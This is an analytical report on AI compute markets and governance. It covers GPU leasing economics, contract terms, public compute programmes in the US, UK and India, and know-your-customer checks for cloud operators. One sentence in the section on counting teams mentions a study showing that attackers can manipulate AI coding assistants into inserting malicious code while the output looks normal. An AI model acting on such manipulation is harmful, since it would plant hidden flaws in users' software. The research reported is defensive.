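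In June, however, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX why it had not filed the Anthropic agreements, the company answered that it did not substantially depend on them, partly because it could easily rent the capacity to others or use it for its own models. That answer is less plausible now that one customer supplies a third of its revenue, but a customer renting compute should still take it seriously as a description of what the owner could do in a shortage.

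SpaceX would have less reason to take back the chips at Colossus 1 than those at Colossus 2. It rented out Colossus 1 after delays in the connections to its other data centres and mismatched chips made the site hard to use for Grok, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Colossus 2 is riskier for tenants because SpaceX was training Grok 5 there when it signed Anthropic's contract.

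A cloud provider can also learn about a rival that rents its chips, because the rival's pattern of use may reveal that a large training run has begun. Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and "gain insight" into its business. All three are also its investors and customers. A contract can forbid the provider's cloud staff to share usage data with its AI researchers, but the rival would struggle to prove a breach.

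Anthropic's response is Anthropic Direct. Partners find the sites and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute from them for five years at a total of $125.2 billion before interest. Forlini describes this as essentially setting up its own data centres, but on these terms Anthropic would still be a tenant, though its landlords would have no competing model. Rivals may still be involved as lenders, since Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. A rival is less dangerous as a lender than as a landlord, because a landlord decides every month who gets scarce chips, while a lender can usually do little until the borrower misses a payment or breaks another condition of the loan.

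### When owning costs less than renting

Suppose that a chip costs $13,000 a year to own, counting its share of the purchase price, interest, building, electricity and staff, and $2.50 an hour to rent. With a yearly cost $C$ and an hourly rent $r$, owning is cheaper if the chip is busy for more than this fraction of the year's 8,760 hours:

$$u^* = \frac{C}{8{,}760\,r} = \frac{13{,}000}{21{,}900} \approx 59\%$$

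The threshold moves quickly with the rent. The H100 prices that Nvidia reports, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, would give 87% and 63% at the same yearly cost. (Those are prices for one-year contracts. Renting by the hour usually costs more, which favours owning.)

Newer chips cost more both to own and to rent. In Nishball and colleagues' model of a GB300 cluster, a neocloud roughly breaks even at Nvidia's average guaranteed price of $2.36 an hour, which implies a full cost of about $20,700 per chip per year. The closely related B300 rented in November for $7.19 an hour by Faisal's figure and $10.85 by EconoTimes'. Owning is cheaper than renting if the chip is in use more than 33% of the time at the first price, or 22% at the second. At November's prices, then, a buyer that keeps its chips busy even half the time would spend less by owning them.

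But an owner is committed for years, and November's prices will not last that long. If rents fall by a fraction $d$ each year, the average rent over $n$ years is

$$\bar r = r_0\,\frac{1-(1-d)^n}{n\,d}$$

where $r_0$ is the rent in the first year. Starting from $7.19, over six years:

| Yearly fall in rents | Average hourly rent | Owning wins above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $7.19 | 33% |
| 25% | $3.94 | 60% |
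| 40% | $2.86 | 83% |
| 50% | $2.36 | 100% |

If rents halve every year, renting is cheaper than owning even for a chip in constant use. For a university, this would be true at a smaller yearly fall in rents, because it pays more than a neocloud for servers and staff. If its costs are a third higher and rents fall 25% a year, owning is cheaper only if it uses its chips more than 80% of the time. A laboratory that needs its chips for two months a year, or 17% of the time, should rent in all these cases unless it can share a cluster with others.

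Nobody knows which row will apply. B300 rents fell in November, but H100 rents had risen the winter before, although most people would have expected an ageing chip to get cheaper. A buyer unsure of both its workload and future rents could own enough chips for its year-round work and rent more for the peaks.

None of this applies to take-or-pay contracts, in which the customer pays the same for idle hours as for busy ones, so the comparison is between two hourly prices. In mid-2026 the going rate for a six-year GB300 contract was about $4.00 an hour, and the neocloud's cost was $2.36. The difference of $1.64 comes to about $14,400 per chip per year. For that money the customer gets the neocloud's staff, sites and place in Nvidia's queue, but no protection against falling rents, because it has committed to a fixed price for all six years. A company with good credit and a finished building would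 normally do better to buy the chips.

Google would pay SpaceX about $276,000 per GPU if their agreement ran its full 33 months, several times the price of any chip Nvidia sold at the time. In return, Google got capacity that was already built and the option to leave after a few months, an option that buyers of chips do not have.

A tenant that makes a long commitment still owes the money if its own customers leave. Anthropic owes its suppliers $542–567 billion over the coming years for computing capacity and related infrastructure, about 12 times its annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic's revenue has been growing fast enough to make the ratio less alarming than it looks, but a slower-growing company that copied the strategy could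 go bankrupt.

### Terms that decide control

**Termination.** A tenant should compare the notice period with its longest job and with the time it would need to find other chips. If a training run takes four months and the landlord can end the lease on 90 days' notice, it can stop the run before it finishes. The parties can agree on different notice periods, for example a year for the landlord and three months for the tenant. A tenant whose landlord can leave on short notice saves its work often, keeps spare capacity elsewhere and accepts price increases it would otherwise refuse.

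Contracts for whole buildings run much longer. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, says Anthropic has a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus owned by the data-centre company TeraWulf. A lease that long keeps the building from being taken back at short notice to train a rival model, but the tenant will have to fill it with several generations of chips.

**Subletting and exclusivity.** A right to sublet lets a tenant recover some of its money when it has rented too much compute. Start-ups that quietly tried to offload servers in late 2026 needed either this right or the owner's permission. The owner will want to approve each subtenant, because otherwise it may not know whose work is running on its chips.

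Exclusivity clauses affect companies that never signed the contract. *Risk Factors*, which appears to come from the prospectus of the chip maker Cerebras, discloses that the company's agreement with OpenAI restricts it from selling certain products and services to certain named competitors. A developer on that list might be turned away and assume that Cerebras had run out of chips. A public body that buys compute for many users should ask the seller whether any existing contract bars it from serving some of them.

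**Audit.** An owner that does not run the chips may want records of who uses them, a lender wants to know that the chips still exist, and a tenant wants proof that it receives the chips it pays for. Without an audit right, a tenant may see only that its jobs have slowed down, and the operator can blame the tenant's software. The right is more useful if the contract specifies which records the operator must keep and for how long, and lets an independent engineer read them. An operator and tenant that compete with each other then need not open their systems to each other.

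**Priority in a shortage.** A promise of "capacity" is weaker than a promise of particular machines. If a power failure shuts down half a site, the operator has to ration what is left among its customers and, at a company like Google or SpaceX, its own researchers. The contract can require it to cut everyone by the same proportion. Many cloud contracts instead offer credits against future bills, which are of little use to a hospital whose system is down.

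SpaceX had to give Google all the promised GPUs by September 30, 2026, with a month's grace. If it missed that deadline, Google could end the contract or take fewer chips for a proportionally lower fee. These terms would have limited Google's bill but would not have supplied the missing chips. A tenant that cannot do without the chips needs a right to replacement capacity at the landlord's expense.

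**Lenders' right to take over.** Lenders to a neocloud or special-purpose vehicle often negotiate a step-in right, which allows them to replace the operator after a default. The tenant can ask for a non-disturbance agreement, which commits any lender that takes over to honour the tenant's contract as long as the tenant keeps paying. The tenant should also have the right to erase its models and data before a new operator gets access to the machines. Without these terms, a tenant may not learn of the default until the operator has been replaced.

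Bankruptcy law protects some tenants better than others. In the United States, a bankrupt company can, with the court's approval, reject a contract that costs it more than it earns. A tenant leasing a building from it can usually stay for the rest of the lease. In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), the Supreme Court gave the example of a law firm that leases a photocopier. The firm can keep using the copier, and paying for it, even if the bankrupt dealer stops servicing it. The same reasoning should help a university that leases chips and keeps them on its own campus. A cloud customer has no machine to keep, so it gets a claim for damages alongside the other creditors.

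Tenants who pay below-market rent most need the non-disturbance agreement. If the market rate is $5 an hour, lenders that take over a cluster will gladly keep a tenant who pays $8, but would like to replace one who negotiated $3.

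## Sharing out time on public and shared compute

Universities and small companies seldom have the bargaining power to negotiate terms like these, so several governments run programmes that get computing time for them. Each programme decides who gets time, how much and for how long, which is called user allocation. A programme that owns its machines can decide this freely, while one that uses other people's machines is limited to what the owners will offer.

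### Whose machines the programmes use

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it in partnership with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Researchers at Northeastern University, for example, study the inner workings of large language models on DeltaAI, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Using existing machines lets a programme start quickly, but the programme can only hand out what its partners offer. A company that gave computing time while chips were plentiful may give less when paying customers want them.

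The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) uses publicly funded supercomputers. The government's guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, lists two: Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Dawn at the University of Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. Running day and night, they could supply about 57 million chip-hours a year. In January 2025 the government said it would expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. World capacity would grow far more than twentyfold if it kept growing 3.3-fold a year, reaching about 390 times its current level in five years.

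The IndiaAI Mission mostly approves private cloud companies to sell time at agreed prices and pays part of the users' bills. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) reports that nineteen companies applied in the first round of bidding and ten passed the technical review. The lowest bid for each type of chip set its price, and other bidders could offer that chip only if they matched it. The government has also ordered its own machine of about 1.1 exaflops for a data centre in Delhi. That is equivalent to between 550 and 1,100 H100s, depending on the numerical precision.

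The European Union's approach is closer to the UK's. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of EuroHPC, which pools publicly funded supercomputers for broad access. The EU's "AI factories" are built around such machines, and the planned Gigafactories would be much larger.

| Programme | Who runs the machines | What the user receives | Who can see and stop the work |
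|---|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR | Public computing centres and companies | Time on a partner's machine, plus data and models | The partner |
| UK AIRR | Universities of Bristol and Cambridge | A fixed number of hours | The university |
| IndiaAI Mission | Mostly private cloud companies | Time at a reduced price | The cloud company, with audits by the programme |

### From application to renewal

All AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. The Gateway route gives researchers and other first-time users up to 10,000 GPU-hours, to use within three months. The Rapid Access route gives small and medium-sized companies up to 20,000 GPU-hours over the same period to develop products that are not yet on the market. The Innovator route offered larger projects between 50,000 and 150,000 GPU-hours over six months. A full Gateway award is enough to run about five GPUs continuously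 for three months. The largest Innovator award could run about 34 GPUs continuously for six months, or a frontier cluster of 100,000 for ninety minutes.

A few companies can also get AIRR time through Sovereign AI, a government investment programme. According to its *Offer Beyond Investment*, the programme gives time to companies it considers strategically significant, judging them on their relevance to UK capability, growth plans, technical quality and how much compute they really need.

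An Indian applicant first registers with a government digital identity and proves it belongs to an eligible group, such as students, start-ups or government bodies. It then submits a project proposal and an estimate of what the computing will cost. IndiaAI, the agency that runs the programme, accepts requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month, and a review committee publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next month. An applicant therefore waits about 15 to 40 days for a decision.

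Requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours do not go to the committee. But the committee reviews any request for a subsidy, however small, according to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research group at the Indian Institute of Science whose project Amazon Web Services supports. At the average price, 5,000 hours cost ₹579,000, so an applicant who avoids review to save time gives up a subsidy of as much as ₹232,000. The committee scores proposals on clarity, national importance, social benefit and the team's experience.

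Monitoring in India includes regular audits and controls on who can log in. Approvals lapse if the user doesn't start within 30 days.

The UK's system is weakest after a team's first award. Gateway lets a team test its software before applying for more time, but applications for Innovator closed on January 16, 2026, and as of June, the guidance listed no successor. Sovereign AI has also closed its first round. A team that finished its Gateway tests in June could show that its method worked but have no larger award to apply for. A programme can avoid this gap by opening each larger round before the smaller awards run out, or by offering a short extension to teams that are waiting.

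### Whom each method favours

Merit review, in which a panel ranks proposals, favours established researchers who have publications and staff to help with applications. India's automatic route for senior researchers requires 150 citations or an h-index of at least 5, meaning five papers cited at least five times each. Review makes more sense for large awards than small ones. At India's average price, 10,000 GPU-hours are worth about $13,000, and having several experts review proposals could easily cost more than the occasional bad award of that size.

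Subsidised prices discourage waste, because users lose money on every idle hour, but they favour users who can pay the rest of the bill. A student who cannot pay 60% of the price gets nothing from a 40% subsidy, and the largest sums go to the largest users. The best-known example is the developer Sarvam. The blog veda.ng relays press reports that Sarvam's bill for 4,096 H100s over six months was ₹2.47 billion, of which the state covered ₹987 million, or 40%. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the state pays the full cost of training foundation models, so Sarvam's terms may be an exception or the policy may have changed.

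A voucher is a fixed sum that the user can spend with any approved provider. It favours small users who know what they need, and it lets them leave a provider that serves them badly. However, the amount of computing time it buys depends on the chip. At the prices India published in May 2025, ₹1 million buys about 17,400 hours on Intel's Gaudi 2, 6,500 on an H100 or 3,100 on a B200. It also buys fewer hours when rental prices rise, as they did for the H100 in the winter of 2025–26.

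Reserved shares protect groups that would lose an open competition, such as students or universities without a computing department. If AIRR reserved a fifth of Isambard-AI for newcomers, they would get about 9.5 million hours a year, enough for 950 full Gateway awards. If only 300 teams applied, two-thirds of those hours would go unused unless the programme released them to other users in time.

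These methods work best for different sizes of request, so a programme can combine them. It could give small awards automatically from a reserved share, save merit review for large ones, and ask companies to pay a larger part of the cost as their awards grow.

### Checking India's figures

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Fund of Funds to Support Development of AI Infrastructure* (2025), an answer to Parliament, gives an average price of ₹115.85 per GPU-hour. With the full 40% subsidy, the user's bill for a thousand chips over 30 days is

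$$0.6 \times 115.85 \times 1{,}000 \times 720 \approx 50 \text{ million rupees}$$

That is about $575,000 at ₹87 to the dollar, and the state pays another ₹33 million. For high-end chips, which average ₹150 an hour, the user pays ₹65 million.

Officials usually quote a lower price. PIB, the government's press office, advertised more than 38,000 "high-end GPUs" at ₹65 an hour. But the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) lists on-demand prices of ₹153 for the most common type of H100 and ₹323 for a B200, or ₹92 and ₹194 after a 40% subsidy. A user who budgets for ₹65 will run out of money early unless a slower chip is good enough.

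The same release gives the number of approved chips as 34,333. In constant use, they would supply 34,333 × 8,760, or about 301 million chip-hours a year. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reports that providers had installed only about 17,300 by June 2025. Later figures, from an IndiaAI letter to providers that *The Economic Times* reported and veda.ng relays, show that providers had committed 33,099 chips. The programme had assigned 12,638 of these to users, who were running 7,418.

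| Stage | Chips | Most they could supply in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, May 2025 | 34,333 | 301 million chip-hours |
| Installed, June 2025 | about 17,300 | 152 million |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | 111 million |
| In use | 7,418 | 65 million |

The Centre for Society and Policy gives a higher count of 22,754 chips allocated by November 2025, which may include chips for projects that had ended or not yet begun.

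Nobody has published how many GPU-hours were delivered. The closest official figure is the number approved. The government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to an August 2026 reply to Parliament cited in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is 3% of what 34,333 chips could supply in a year.

That figure almost certainly leaves out the foundation models. Sarvam's chips alone would supply about 17.7 million hours in six months, nearly twice as much as all 237 projects together. The subsidies also suggest an omission. IndiaAI's public register, *Number of Our Users*, shows ₹13.3 billion of subsidy allocated, though without a date. If the 237 projects had used only B200s and the state had paid the whole bill, 9.3 million hours would have cost ₹3 billion. The hours delivered are therefore probably well above 9 million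 a year, but could hardly exceed 65 million unless use has risen since the letter.

Demand was still weak in October 2026. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government plans to encourage providers to sell spare GPU time to customers anywhere in the world.

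Price is probably only part of the reason. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) argues that the subsidy removes a financial barrier but adds an administrative one, because a programme with limited subsidised time has to vet applicants strictly. To be eligible under IndiaAI's rules, for example, start-ups need experience in AI and either ₹5 million in annual revenue or ₹10 million in funding. Some listed prices also look unusable. In May 2025, one version of the H200 was listed at ₹140 an hour for one chip, ₹680 for two and ₹1,125 for eight. The single-chip price may be so low because the provider wanted to win the category and had few such chips to rent.

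The next round shifts the risk of idle chips to the state. Business Standard reports that the government will buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs and pass it on to users as they apply. If it buys every hour at about ₹115, the bill will be about ₹50 billion, almost half the Mission's budget of ₹104 billion. Like other take-or-pay contracts, this will help providers raise money, but the price may look high by the fifth year.

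### What counts of teams and projects leave out

NSF reports that NAIRR has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. These counts are a poor measure of how much computing anyone received. If each team had received 10,000 chip-hours, the total would be 6 million, which 685 chips could supply in a year. At 150,000 each, the total would be 90 million, which would take more than 10,000 chips running for a year.

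Counts of teams also leave out the teams the programme refused, how long the successful ones waited, and whether they could have got the computing time elsewhere. Individual projects are better evidence that the access was worthwhile. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR to show that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code while their output looked normal. Researchers at Cornell built KnotGym, a simulated test in which AI models tie and untie knots, and found that the models performed worse as the knots became more complex.

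Totals can also hide which users benefit. *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports that 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026 belonged to government bodies and 46 to start-ups and other small companies. The programme's publicity is mostly about start-ups, researchers and students. That would be fair if the government projects were small, but nobody can check this without the GPU hours each project received.

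A programme should publish the hours each class of user requested, was awarded and received, in H100-equivalents, along with the median wait. India is closer to this than its totals suggest, because its register already has columns for each user's class, number and type of chips, provider, subsidy and project length. Adding a column for hours used would supply most of the missing data.

Budgets and chip counts are much poorer measures than delivered hours. By February 2026, IndiaAI had received ₹4 billion of the Mission's ₹104 billion, according to a parliamentary answer cited by veda.ng, while ministers were announcing 38,000 chips. Delivered hours at least show that somebody had the chip, although a badly written program can keep it busy without achieving anything.

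### Rules for a shared resource

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had shared for generations without exhausting them. She found that lasting arrangements tended to follow eight principles, which Garrido-Merchán applies to data, models and compute. The principles include clear boundaries, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.

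Different rules matter for compute than for a fishery. An operator can close an account in seconds, whereas keeping outsiders away from a fishery is expensive. Unused chip-hours are also lost, unlike fish left in the sea to breed, so the main danger is hoarding rather than overuse. A team that doubts it will get a second award has a reason to request more time than it needs and hold on to it, just as chip buyers pad their orders in a shortage.

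Monitoring takes little extra work because the operator already records which chips each project has reserved and how busy they are. If the programme shares those records with all its users, a team waiting for time can see which projects are leaving reserved chips idle. The records only have to include the number of chips and hours, so they can leave out what the work is about.

Suppose a project reserves 40 chips but uses only ten. In the first month, the operator could send a warning and offer help, since faulty software is a likely cause. If nothing changes, the operator could cut the reservation to 15 chips in the second month and return the project to the queue in the third. It would impose an immediate ban only for deliberate breaches, such as reselling time. India's 30-day deadline is much less flexible, because a laboratory whose only engineer falls ill loses its whole approval, just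 like one that never intended to start.

Ostrom's principles also require that what users take should relate to what they contribute. Takshashila Institution notes that IndiaAI doesn't require users to share the models or datasets they produce. A strict sharing rule would drive away many companies, so a programme might ask for more in return from projects whose bills it pays in full. It could also take a financial stake in the companies it subsidises. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that India's government may receive 1–2% of Sarvam through convertible instruments linked to the compute subsidy, in connection with a funding round valuing the company at $1.5 billion. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $15–30 million, more than the roughly $11 million subsidy.

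The programmes differ most from Ostrom's model in who makes the rules. Garrido-Merchán considers users' power to change the rules the clearest difference between a commons and a firm or regulator, yet counts NAIRR and EuroHPC as examples of shared stewardship, which seems generous. More than 600 researchers, students and providers could give feedback at NAIRR's annual meeting in March 2026, but giving feedback is not the same as voting on quotas. In India, a committee decides. A cluster that several universities buy together fits the model better, because its members can write their own rules. Those members might favour themselves, however, so newcomers should have seats on the committee, and a refused applicant should be able to get a second opinion within days, since an award may last only three months.

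Large systems can also divide these decisions between levels of government. The Indian state of Gujarat opened its own GPU pool in September 2026 for its departments, public institutions and selected start-ups (ProKerala, *Gujarat rolls out state-wide GPU framework to support AI projects*, 2026). The people who run a state pool can judge local projects more easily than a committee in Delhi can, and they could send their largest requests to the national programme. The two programmes should at least share records, because otherwise a team could hold idle chips in both.

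### Dependence on the same suppliers

Public programmes buy much the same chips as everyone else. Nvidia made 84% of the chips in the UK's two machines and at least 77% of those in India's first round, since the 18,693 chips in that round included 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s. All the chips on India's May 2025 price list came from four US companies: Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon. According to Digital India, a government website, GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country".

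It is less clear how much the programmes add to those companies' sales. Indian providers had already installed 14,461 of the first 18,693 chips when the government announced its prices, so the first round led them to buy at most about 4,200 more. At $30,000 each, those would have cost roughly $127 million. The plan to buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs could add more, because providers can order chips knowing that the state will pay for their use. At the same price, those chips would add about $300 million in sales.

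The programmes do more to reduce dependence on the hyperscalers. A British researcher on Isambard-AI uses a machine run by the University of Bristol, and most Indian users rent from domestic companies. Even so, some of India's approved capacity appears to be Amazon's own cloud under another seller's name. The bids for Amazon's chips used Amazon's product codes and were about 11% below the market price for on-demand use, as one would expect from a reseller with a small margin. By comparison, the bids for several types of H100 were more than 60% below the market price.

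A flat percentage subsidy also favours expensive chips. At 40%, the state contributes ₹129 for each hour on a B200 and ₹23 for each hour on a Gaudi 2. A fixed sum per H100-equivalent hour would give users a reason to choose whichever chip does the work most cheaply, which might not be one of Nvidia's. On a one-month booking in May 2025, AMD's MI325X cost ₹123 an hour and Nvidia's H100 cost ₹134, although the MI325X is faster according to its specifications.

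Users who have written their software for Nvidia's chips may still find switching too much work. The UK is offering companies money to work on this problem. One of the first four challenges in Sovereign AI's £180 million procurement scheme is for hardware or software that makes AIRR more efficient and helps different types of chips work together. A programme that can move its users between Nvidia and AMD can bargain for a better price, though it will still depend on TSMC.

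## Assigning responsibility among owners, operators and users

When a public programme pays a private cloud company to serve its users, the state, the company and the user each know only part of what happens on the chips. Commercial arrangements can involve more parties. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for China's Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. An investigator would have had four companies to question, including Nvidia. After US action against entities in Malaysia, the Malaysian government began preparing an advisory for data-centre operators.

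Outsiders can seldom reconstruct the chain of owners, operators and users. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected over 13,000 public documents and found links among about 9,700 organisations, but public documents omit private deals. The search started from 36 large model developers, so it could easily have missed a small reseller.

### One chain, seven parties

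Suppose a US company sells 1,000 AI chips to a special-purpose vehicle, which leases them to a cloud operator. The operator keeps them in a rented building in Belgium. A reseller rents 256 of the chips and divides them among 30 customers. One customer, a start-up in California, uses 64 chips to train and run a model that generates speech. It sells access to 400 businesses, one of which is the final customer.

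| Party | Can see | Can stop | Must report | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | The buyer, and any users the buyer names | Future deliveries and support | Exports, where a licence requires it | Shareholders, export authorities |
| Financing vehicle | Lease payments, a list of the chips | Little before a default, then the operator's lease | Its accounts, to lenders | Lenders and investors |
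| Building owner | Electricity use, visitors | Power and entry for the whole site | Energy use | Its tenant, local authorities |
| Cloud operator | The reseller's account, chips in use, network traffic | Any chip, or the reseller's whole account | Serious security incidents | The vehicle, the reseller, the cybersecurity authority |
| Reseller | Its customers' names, payments and hours | One customer's account | Usually nothing about AI use | The operator, its customers |
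| AI developer | Code, training data, requests and outputs | The model, or one business's access | Serious AI incidents, but only if it is much larger | The reseller, its customers, privacy regulators |
| Final customer | What it does with the speech | Its own use | Whatever the rules of its trade require | The people it calls, the courts |

A court can order any of these parties to disclose more. Without such an order, those with the most power to stop work know the least about it. The building owner could end the final customer's use only by cutting off all 1,000 chips, whereas the start-up could close just that customer's account.

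Most of these companies have contracts only with those directly before and after them in the chain, so the operator has no contract with the start-up, and anyone the final customer harms has no contract with any of them. The legal owner of the chips is also a poor contact because it may be a special-purpose vehicle with no employees. An investigator relying on a chip register that lists only owners could therefore reach a company that can do little except pass on the inquiry.

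### Four roles for the cloud operator

The operator is best placed to connect owners with users. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they already use banks and airlines. The proposal covers customers that train or run the most advanced models. It would also cover companies that use their own chips, so Google could not avoid the rules by classifying its use as internal.

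Heim and colleagues describe four roles for the operator. As a securer, it protects the building, machines and network, while customers look after their own software, passwords and staff. Heim and colleagues judge that a careful operator and customer can keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state-backed group. Such groups have good reason to try. According to the law firm WilmerHale's guidance, *Data Center Security* (2026), US data centres hold sensitive data and controlled chips, and depend on control systems that an intruder could manipulate.

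The EU's NIS2 directive already requires medium-sized and large cloud and data-centre operators to manage cyber risks and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. US requirements depend more on the type of data, with special rules for health records and defence information.

A record keeper stores information about who used which chips and for how long. Operators already keep these records for billing and maintenance, and after an incident the records can link a machine to a customer. The EU requires data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their energy use and data traffic. The hypothetical site's 1,000 chips draw about 1.3 megawatts, so it would have to report, but these reports do not identify customers. Neither the EU nor the United States appears to have a general rule requiring operators to record what AI customers use rented chips for.

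A verifier goes further and checks whether customers truthfully report their identity, the kind of work they run and how much computing it uses. Some US export licences require part of this. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, these licences require the company receiving the chips to screen its customers and keep prohibited users from accessing the chips remotely. The requirement applies to particular chips and does not oblige cloud companies in general to check what AI developers report.

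An operator acting as an enforcer cuts off or slows customers that break the rules. Operators can easily close an account, but they cannot single out a dangerous model within it without seeing the customer's code or data. US sanctions law already forbids serving listed customers, and the export rule of November 2026 requires licences for large-scale service to Chinese firms. But in 2024 Heim and colleagues found no explicit US power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model merely because someone might misuse it later. The powers they examined did not cover risks from domestic developers either.

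### Know-your-customer checks, step by step

Know-your-customer checks come from banking. When a start-up asks a reseller for 64 chips, the reseller first has to establish the start-up's identity. It can collect a legal name, address, phone number and email address, and find out where the payment comes from. Customers can fake much of this, so the reseller should check it against a company register and the name on the bank account.

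The next party is the **controlling owner**, the person behind the company. The US proposal of January 2024 defined a "beneficial owner" as anyone who holds at least 25% of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. The 25% threshold alone is easy to avoid. If five partners own 20% each, none of them reaches it. Someone who owns half of a holding company that owns 40% of the customer has an indirect stake of only 20%. The control test is meant to catch such people, but to apply it the reseller has to ask who appoints the directors and who can overrule them. For a very large customer with a complicated structure, Heim and colleagues suggest the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use, which can include commissioning an intelligence report.

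The provider should also ask about purpose. The US proposal left this out of its minimum data, so a provider could have complied without learning what the chips were for. Heim and colleagues propose that large customers declare their purpose and that the operator compare the declaration with the chip use and network traffic it already observes. In one line of research, software identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs a job used, based on data from over 3,000 jobs. But researchers had run most of those jobs themselves, and real customers' work would be messier.

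Even an error rate of 5% would be a problem. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 large jobs a month, ten of them are training runs that it must report, and its software misjudges 5% of jobs of either kind. The share of flagged jobs that are really reportable is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 9{,}990} \approx 2\%$$

An operator that reported every flag to the government would wrongly report about 500 jobs a month. It needs to question the customer first.

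The **size of use** is easier to establish, because the operator's bills show how many chips a customer had and for how long. If each chip can perform $R$ operations a second and runs at a fraction $u$ of that speed for $t$ seconds, the number of chips needed to reach $10^{26}$ operations, a common legal threshold, is

$$N = \frac{10^{26}}{R\,u\,t}$$

Heim and colleagues put this at around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of full speed. That looks too high, because the formula gives about 38,000 at the H100's 16-bit speed of about 990 trillion operations a second. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve the number of chips again. An operator that looked only for customers with 60,000 chips would miss some of the runs it was supposed to find.

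A customer can also split its work between operators. If it rents 20,000 chips from each of two operators, neither sees a run that crosses the threshold at 16-bit precision. Banks face the same problem when customers break a large payment into small ones. Heim and colleagues propose that operators record the rate of use as well as the total, and share limited information with one another.

Finally, the reseller needs a rule for when a change in use requires a review. Sensible triggers would be a new controlling owner, a new source of payment, a tenfold increase in use or a plan to sublet. Under a similar rule in the US proposal, a provider had to verify an American customer only if a foreign beneficial owner joined the account or the customer resold part of it to a foreigner. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 export rule also covers changes of use after delivery, even when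 the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

### The US proposal of January 2024

A general rule requiring US cloud providers to check customers' identities was first proposed in response to hackers, who could rent a US server under a false name, use it for an attack, and replace it before investigators identified them. On January 19, 2021, the day before leaving office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks. The department asked for comments that September and received 21. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who train large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks.

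The two orders led the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) to propose a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). US providers would have collected basic information from all customers, but verified only the foreign ones and their foreign beneficial owners. Each provider would have written its own procedures, including what to do when a check failed and how a legitimate customer could correct a mistake. The Commerce Secretary could also have restricted accounts linked to particular foreigners or countries with a record of malicious use.

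The proposal treated a US reseller as a provider in its own right, but allowed it to adopt the identity programme of the company whose capacity it sold. US providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers verify customers and report large training runs. The definition of a US provider excluded foreign subsidiaries, which left a sizeable gap because American companies run many data centres abroad.

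Comments on the proposed rule closed on April 29, 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. In a March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The revocation did not cover the 2021 order, so the identity checks could still return.

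A narrower measure was also short-lived. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* reproduces guidance from January 2025 that cloud providers should treat it as a warning sign if they were helping to train certain advanced models for companies based outside a list of approved countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule behind that guidance, and in November 2026 formally removed most of it, including the category of model weights on which the warning depended. For now, US cloud companies' duties to check customers come mainly from export controls and sanctions, which cover a limited set of customers and uses.

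### Duties in AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, place their heaviest duties on frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law places duties on a company merely for renting out chips. Google and Amazon must comply for the frontier models they develop, but neither law requires them to check their cloud customers. SB 53's section on compute sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

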